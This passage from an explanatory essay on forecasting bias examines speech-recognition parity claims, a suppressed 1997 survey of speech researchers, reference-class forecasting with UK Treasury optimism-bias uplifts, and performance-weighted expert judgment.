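The statement about transcription comes closest to a field-best forecast, because it is only about accuracy. The usual test was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. Researchers measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the machines' error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, against an estimated 4% for people.

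Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft found that the 4% came from a "personal communication" with no clear source, so they measured human performance themselves (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2016). They added the test recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch of work for professional transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both Switchboard and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

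IBM then hired three transcribers and had a fourth check their work. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) concluded that people transcribed more accurately than Microsoft had reported, and that human parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, which might have made them more careful.

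| Word error rate, % | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's three transcribers, average before checking | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was tiny. The test contains about 21,400 words, so 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words.

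IBM set a harder standard than the survey did. The survey asked about the average individual, while Saon and colleagues compared their system with the best of three transcribers, after a colleague had checked her work. Choosing the lowest of three error rates also makes people look slightly better than they are, because the lowest rate is usually due partly to luck. Before checking, the three transcribers had an average error rate of 5.7% on Switchboard, and IBM's system had already beaten that with 5.5%.

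By the survey's standard, machines reached human accuracy on Switchboard by 2016 or 2017. The 1997 median of 2020 was three or four years too late, and the 2009 median of 2035 was 18 or 19 years too late.

On CallHome, the same comparison favours people, who had an error rate of 7.9% against the system's 10.3% in 2017. IBM's new system still had an error rate of 10.0% in 2021, so the 1997 median was too early for this kind of speech. Saon and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two tests to the training data. It included 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, so the system had already learned their voices, and most of it was less casual than the CallHome conversations.

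Newer comparisons are mixed as well:

- On American religious radio, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) found a 5.14% difference between machine and human transcripts, but only 2.57% between two human transcripts of the same recordings.
- For *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people and machines transcribed licence plate numbers from damaged radio audio. People did better than Google's system, but a system based on OpenAI's Whisper did better than people when the bursts of interference were short.
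- *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system built for one Czech speaker with a severe speech impairment. Strangers could understand almost nothing this person said, but the best of four personal assistants still transcribed it significantly better than the system.

Conversations with several speakers remain difficult. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) calls them "one of the central open problems in speech processing". Therefore, no single date for human parity can be right for all speech. Tests on conversation also lack perfect reference transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that human transcribers, who make mistakes, write the "correct" transcripts.

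Moore's timeline quotes Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, as saying in January 2016 that speech recognition would reach human parity within three years. His colleagues claimed parity that October. His forecast was much closer to the date of that claim than the median answer of 2030 in the survey a year earlier. Huang knew what Microsoft was building, but the company also chose the test and measured the human error rate, so the claim wasn't an independent check of his forecast.

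### The results that attendees agreed not to publish

When Moore presented the 1997 results at the workshop, people found them surprisingly negative. After what Moore and Marxer call a "lively discussion" about how funding agencies might react, attendees agreed not to publish them. The results first appeared in 2005, along with those from 2003.

The attendees worried that the dates would discourage funders, but most of those dates turned out to be too early. A funder who believed the survey in 1997 would have expected too much of speech technology, at least in everyday use.

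In 1997 the median respondent expected most new PCs to have dictation by 2000. By 2003 the median had moved to 2010. Publishing the surveys on time would have let outsiders compare the two that year, giving them a reason to doubt the other dates sooner.

The same decision could bias the public record in other fields. If researchers publish surveys with optimistic results and hold back pessimistic ones, readers will think the field is more optimistic than it is, even if every respondent answers honestly. We know about the 1997 survey only because Moore eventually published it.

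Concern about funders might also affect the answers. Moore and Marxer say that attendees felt more secure about voicing their opinions in 2003, but only 4 of the 105 respondents signed their answers that year, compared with 18 of 81 in 1997. The 2003 respondents gave later dates and answered "never" more often, so there is no sign that they tried to please funding agencies. Anonymity may have made it easier for them to be frank.

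### Only 21 respondents

Moore collected the first two surveys at the workshop, where 45% and 47% of attendees returned the form. The later surveys were online. Only 61 people replied in 2015, despite record attendance at the workshop, and 21 replied in 2021, when the workshop was also online.

Moore and Marxer describe the 2021 results as "a dramatic increase in optimism". The share of "never" answers fell from 17% to 2% (about six of 252 answers), but the median date changed little, from ten years ahead to nine.

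More than half of the earlier "never" answers came from the two joking statements. In 2015, 76% of respondents said hoarseness would never be a leading cause of missed work, but in 2021 only 10% did. No technical advance obviously explains this drop. A different kind of person may have replied, or people may have taken the statements more or less seriously than before. On the other ten statements, the share of "never" answers fell from about 8% to less than 1%, a much smaller drop in percentage points.

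With 21 respondents, the median for each statement is the 11th answer in order. Even if the respondents were a random sample of speech researchers, a 95% confidence interval for the field's median would run from about the 6th answer to the 16th. They probably were not, because most people who could have replied did not.

Moore and Marxer also think the high share of signed answers suggests respondents took care. But the five surveys had 18, 4, 27, 7 and 13 signed answers, so more people signed in 2009 than in 2021. The share rose to 62% mainly because anonymous respondents fell from 54 in 2015 to 8 in 2021.

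If anonymous respondents are generally more pessimistic, losing them could explain some of the apparent optimism. Moore and Marxer could test this by comparing signed and anonymous answers within the earlier surveys. Until someone does, the shift toward later dates from 1997 to 2009 is better established than the turn toward optimism in 2021, because at least 81 people answered each of the three surveys from that earlier period.

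### Experience, outsiders and the public

In 2009, Moore found no correlation between respondents' time in the field and their optimism. Seniority didn't predict AI researchers' forecasts in 2016 either. If researchers learned from missed dates, those who had worked in the field longest should have given later dates. These findings are evidence against the idea that newcomers cause the optimism, but they also suggest that experience doesn't correct it.

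Speech researchers were more cautious than the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books supplied six of the statements added in 2003. The median respondent gave a later date than Kurzweil did for all six. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most text to computers by 2009. The median answer in 2003 was 2100, and 47% of respondents said it would never happen.

Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, gave members of the public a modified version of the survey and found that they were more optimistic than the experts about what the technology might offer. Those who still preferred typing mainly cited poor accuracy, privacy concerns and the need to be online.

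The researchers' later dates don't necessarily count against the argument that optimists are more likely to become researchers, because that argument is about people with the same knowledge. Speech researchers knew much more than the public about what machines still got wrong, so they could be unusually hopeful and still give later dates than a member of the public whose main experience of speech recognition was an iPhone.

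## How estimates and surveys can be corrected

No single correction would have fixed the 1997 speech survey. Adding a few years to every date would have improved most of the forecasts about everyday use, but it would have pushed back the forecast for transcription on Switchboard, which was already too late. Teams' estimates for their own systems are easier to correct, because they are usually too optimistic and teams can check them against the results of earlier projects.

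### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. It removes the average error of similar past estimates, and nobody has to know what caused the error as long as the same causes still apply. The engineer who predicted a score of 75 could use it like this:

1. **Choose the class.** She decides which past contest entries resemble hers before she looks at how they did.
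2. **Collect the outcomes.** For each entry, she finds the score its team predicted and the score it got. She also notes how many teams dropped out.
3. **Place the case.** She decides whether her system is typical of the class or differs in a way that has mattered before.
4. **Adjust.** She corrects her estimate by the error that is usual for systems like hers.

Say she finds 20 entries in which the median prediction was 4 points too high and one in five was more than 9 points too high. If her system is typical, her best guess should be 71, and she has about an 80% chance of scoring at least 66.

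The outcomes used to correct estimates have to come from contests or neutral comparisons, which Boulesteix and colleagues liken to late-stage drug trials. A correction based on scores that teams publish for their own systems would contain the bias it is meant to remove.

The third step is the hardest. If her system has three untried parts and most of the others had one, she could use only the four entries that had three. But if individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, cutting the sample from 20 entries to four raises the standard error of the average from 1.3 points to 3. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) recommends using 20 to 30 similar past projects. The consultants who wrote it use the method themselves, so they have an interest in its reputation.

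A funder who picks the highest of several corrected forecasts must still lower it, because the correction doesn't remove the inflation that comes from choosing the highest.

### The UK Treasury's uplifts

The British government has required a version of this procedure for large projects since 2003. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials must raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits, using the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts. Organisations without such records can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from a 2002 review of past projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald:

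| Project type | Early addition to cost, % | Target by contract award, % | Early addition to construction time, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Non-standard buildings | 51 | 4 | 39 |
| Standard civil engineering | 44 | 3 | 20 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66 | 6 | 25 |
| Equipment and development | 200 | 10 | 54 |

The early additions are the average overruns that Mott MacDonald found when it compared final results with estimates made early in planning. The last row covers software and "leading edge projects", so an official planning a new computer system would start by tripling its estimated cost.

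HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an unusual civil engineering project estimated to cost £100 million. Adding 66% for optimism bias raises this to £166 million. The planners then identify a risk that would add £30 million, and they spend £10 million to prevent it. This raises the basic cost to £110 million and cuts the addition from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

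In another official example, planners of a specialist hospital reduce the addition from 51% to 39% by dealing with about a quarter of the usual causes of overruns. Such reductions bring back the inside view, because planners who are too optimistic about a project may also be too optimistic about which risks they have prevented. HM Treasury's guidance therefore calls for clear evidence and independent checks before anyone reduces the figure.

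### Whether the uplifts improved accuracy

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large UK transport projects approved after 2003 with the 50 projects in Mott MacDonald's review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The government had set budgets that it expected half of the projects to meet, and 62% met them.

The median project came in about 5% under budget, so the method removed the bias from the typical project and may have slightly overcorrected. But individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Adding the same percentage to every estimate can't show which projects will go over budget. The students who connected their past to a new assignment had a similar result.

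The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates what the method achieved. Nearly all of the later projects were roads, while the earlier ones also included buildings and equipment. The estimates may also come from different project stages. HM Treasury describes Mott MacDonald's percentages as overruns from an early business case, but Park measured overruns from the approval of construction, when designs were complete.

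The stage makes a large difference. For British rail projects, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, in *Optimism Bias Study*, used data on 2,050 projects to recommend these additions:

| Stage of the estimate | Addition to cost, % |
|---|---|
| Defining the project and checking feasibility | 64 |
| Choosing an option | 18 |
| Developing that option | 9 |
| Detailed design | 4 |

The last three percentages are so small partly because they apply to estimates that planners have already raised after a risk assessment. Adding 64% to a £100 million estimate at the detailed design stage would overshoot the recommended figure by £60 million.

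Park's second comparison is more convincing because it uses projects from the same period, again mostly roads. In the United States, which did not use reference-class forecasting, 68 projects had budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects met them. The two countries may differ in other ways, though, and the American overruns varied less than the British ones.

Fewer overruns don't necessarily mean lower costs, because a larger budget is easier to meet. Managers may also spend the extra money because it is there. De Reyck and colleagues recommend holding a reserve for a whole group of projects instead of adding the extra money to individual budgets.

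Planners can also undo a correction they know is coming. If officials will add 66%, a planner who wants a final figure of about £100 million can submit an estimate of £60 million. Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into infrastructure planning, thought it had less potential where people misstate costs deliberately. Kahneman thought it could still work if independent agencies checked the figures. Park agrees with Kahneman, but a drop in overruns can't show whether the original estimates were mistaken or dishonest.

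*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons with conventional forecasting favoured it, including one that used 420 buildings in Turkey. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. Some critics argue that overruns result more from complexity and uncertainty than from planners' bias. The cause matters for preventing overruns, but planners can correct a consistent average error without knowing what produces it.

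### Weighting experts by their performance

When there are no similar past cases, an organisation may average the estimates of a panel of experts. This gives a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model to deal with this.

Each expert first answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between her low and middle values, 45% between her middle and high values, and 5% above her high values.

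The calibration score compares these expected shares, $p_i$, with the actual shares, $s_i$, over $N$ questions:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so 1 is the best possible score. Two experts who answered 20 seed questions about systems' test scores might get these results:

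| True answers | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.57 | 0.002 |

The second expert was usually too optimistic. An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. If these two experts had equal information scores, the first would get about 300 times the weight of the second. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore experts who score below it.

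To test performance weighting fairly, researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest, just as a tuned system should be tested on data that wasn't used to tune it. Colson and Cooke tested Cooke's own method this way on 33 panels in *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment* (2017). Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the panels on a measure that combines calibration and information. Its forecasts on the held-out questions were much more precise than the equally weighted ones, but less well calibrated. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much calibration a decision-maker would give up for narrower ranges.

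Reputation is a poor substitute for seed questions. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine and ecology. The experts rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions about their subject. They largely agreed about who would do best, even in workshops where most had just met. But no workshop showed a statistically significant correlation between these ratings and accuracy. The groups had at most 25 people, so a weak relationship is still possible. In the final answers, higher-rated experts did better in five of the six workshops, and the average correlation was about 0.2.

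Performance weighting can remove the influence of unusually biased experts, but not a bias that the whole panel shares. Organisers can estimate that shared error from the seed questions and subtract it, which combines the classical model with reference-class forecasting.

### A better survey of a field

To estimate some of the respondents' bias, survey organisers could start by asking each respondent to forecast both the score her own system will get on a test by a given date and the best score anyone will get on it by then. Each forecast should include a best guess and a range. Half of the respondents should answer about their own system first and half about the best score first, in case the first answer influences the second. Organisers could then use the signed errors to check whether people who overrate their own systems also overrate the field.

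Organisers should also assign different wordings at random and publish the result for each. The AI surveys showed that wording can change an estimated date by decades. Publishing separate results lets readers see how large this error is, which they couldn't tell from a single averaged date, but it doesn't remove the error.

Some of the milestones in a survey should be due within a year or two, with a rule for deciding whether each has happened. Say respondents give 20 such milestones an average chance of 40%, so they expect eight to happen, but 12 do. If the milestones were independent and each had a 40% chance, 12 or more would happen only 6% of the time, so the respondents were probably too cautious. The evidence is weaker if one advance caused several of the 12. These milestones can also serve as seed questions for weighting the respondents.

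Reporting the response rate lets readers work out how much non-response could affect the result. If 15% of those invited reply, and 60% of them expect a milestone by 2040, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Organisers can narrow this range by choosing 200 non-respondents at random and trying hard to get answers from them, perhaps by paying them. If nearly all of the 200 reply and half expect the milestone by 2040, the best estimate for everyone invited is about 52%.

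Respondents should also predict the median answer of their peers. In the earlier example, where everyone answered 25 years because they thought their colleagues expected 40, the organisers would see that everyone had predicted 40 and nobody had answered it. If they knew that respondents had given this supposed view a quarter of the weight, they could recover the private estimate:

$$\frac{25 - 0.25 \times 40}{0.75} = 20 \text{ years}$$

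They usually won't know that weight, but a large gap between the predicted and actual medians would be a sign that respondents had misjudged their colleagues.

Finally, the organisers should commit to a publication date and a method of analysis before they see any answers, and leave a copy with someone outside the field. The attendees who suppressed the 1997 speech survey decided to do so after seeing the results. An advance commitment would have made that harder, and would also stop organisers from choosing the headline date they like best.

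### When a correction makes a forecast worse

The engineer's guess of 75 was 5 points too high for her own system but 6 points too low for the winner. If her record shows that she overrates her own systems by 5 points, subtracting 5 makes the guess exactly right for her system but 11 points too low for the winner.

Correcting for optimism can also make forecast dates worse. Lengthening the waiting times that AI researchers predicted in 2016 by half would have made their forecasts for the first few years less accurate. Late theses and over-budget railways are therefore a poor reason to add years to a forecast of when anyone in a field will first reach a given result.

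Short-range milestones are a better guide, but they may not be much help in correcting forecasts of distant ones. Suppose a survey's two-year forecasts are six months too early. A 30-year forecast should be corrected to 30.5 years if respondents are always six months too early, or to 37.5 if they always underestimate the wait by the same proportion. Long-range forecasts could even be too late. The 2016 researchers' early record did not indicate how inaccurate their dates for advanced mathematics now look.

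People can also choose a reference class to get the answer they want. HM Treasury says that one project can meet the criteria for both standard and non-standard work. For civil engineering, the early addition to the estimated cost is 44% for standard projects and 66% for non-standard ones. If a road is estimated at £100 million and is worth building only for less than £150 million, it passes as a standard project, at £144 million, but fails as a non-standard one, at £166 million.

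Planners have even more freedom in choosing which statistic to use. Among 5,303 computing projects in Oxford Global Projects' data, the median cost overrun was zero and the average was 42%, because some projects went far over budget. A planner with a £10 million software project could use the median and leave the estimate unchanged, use the average and raise it to £14.2 million, or use HM Treasury's 200% and raise it to £30 million. The median describes a typical project, while the average reflects the cost of many projects taken together. The Treasury's figure comes from a different set of projects and an earlier planning stage.

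Planners could prevent some of this by choosing the class and the statistic before they see the estimate, or by leaving the choice to someone with no stake in the project. They can also publish the whole range of past outcomes. The Department for Transport's *TAG* guidance on appraising transport projects includes a workbook with the full curves from Oxford Global Projects, so readers can see how the adjustment changes with the risk they are willing to accept. For UK roads, the median overrun was 18% and the 80th percentile was 37%. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £118 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £137 million for an 80% chance.

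### One set of answers, two corrections

Suppose five researchers say in 2026 how long their field will take to reach a milestone. One analyst thinks they are as optimistic about the field as the thesis students were about their own work, so she multiplies each answer by 1.64. Another thinks they underestimate what the best of many teams will do, which makes their answers too long by the same factor, so he divides each by 1.64.

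| Respondent | Raw answer, years | If answers are too early | If answers are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| B | 15 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| C | 20 | 32.8 | 12.2 |
| D | 30 | 49.2 | 18.3 |
| E | 60 | 98.4 | 36.6 |
| **Median date** | **2046** | **2059** | **2038** |

The two corrected dates are about 21 years apart, slightly more than the 20 years the median respondent expected to wait. The gap grows with the forecast, so a raw answer of 40 years would produce corrected dates 41 years apart.

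Someone who thought the two analysts equally likely to be right could average their medians, which gives 22.5 years, or about 2049, less than three years from the uncorrected date. Without evidence about the direction of the bias, correcting for it barely changes the best guess but greatly widens the range of plausible dates.
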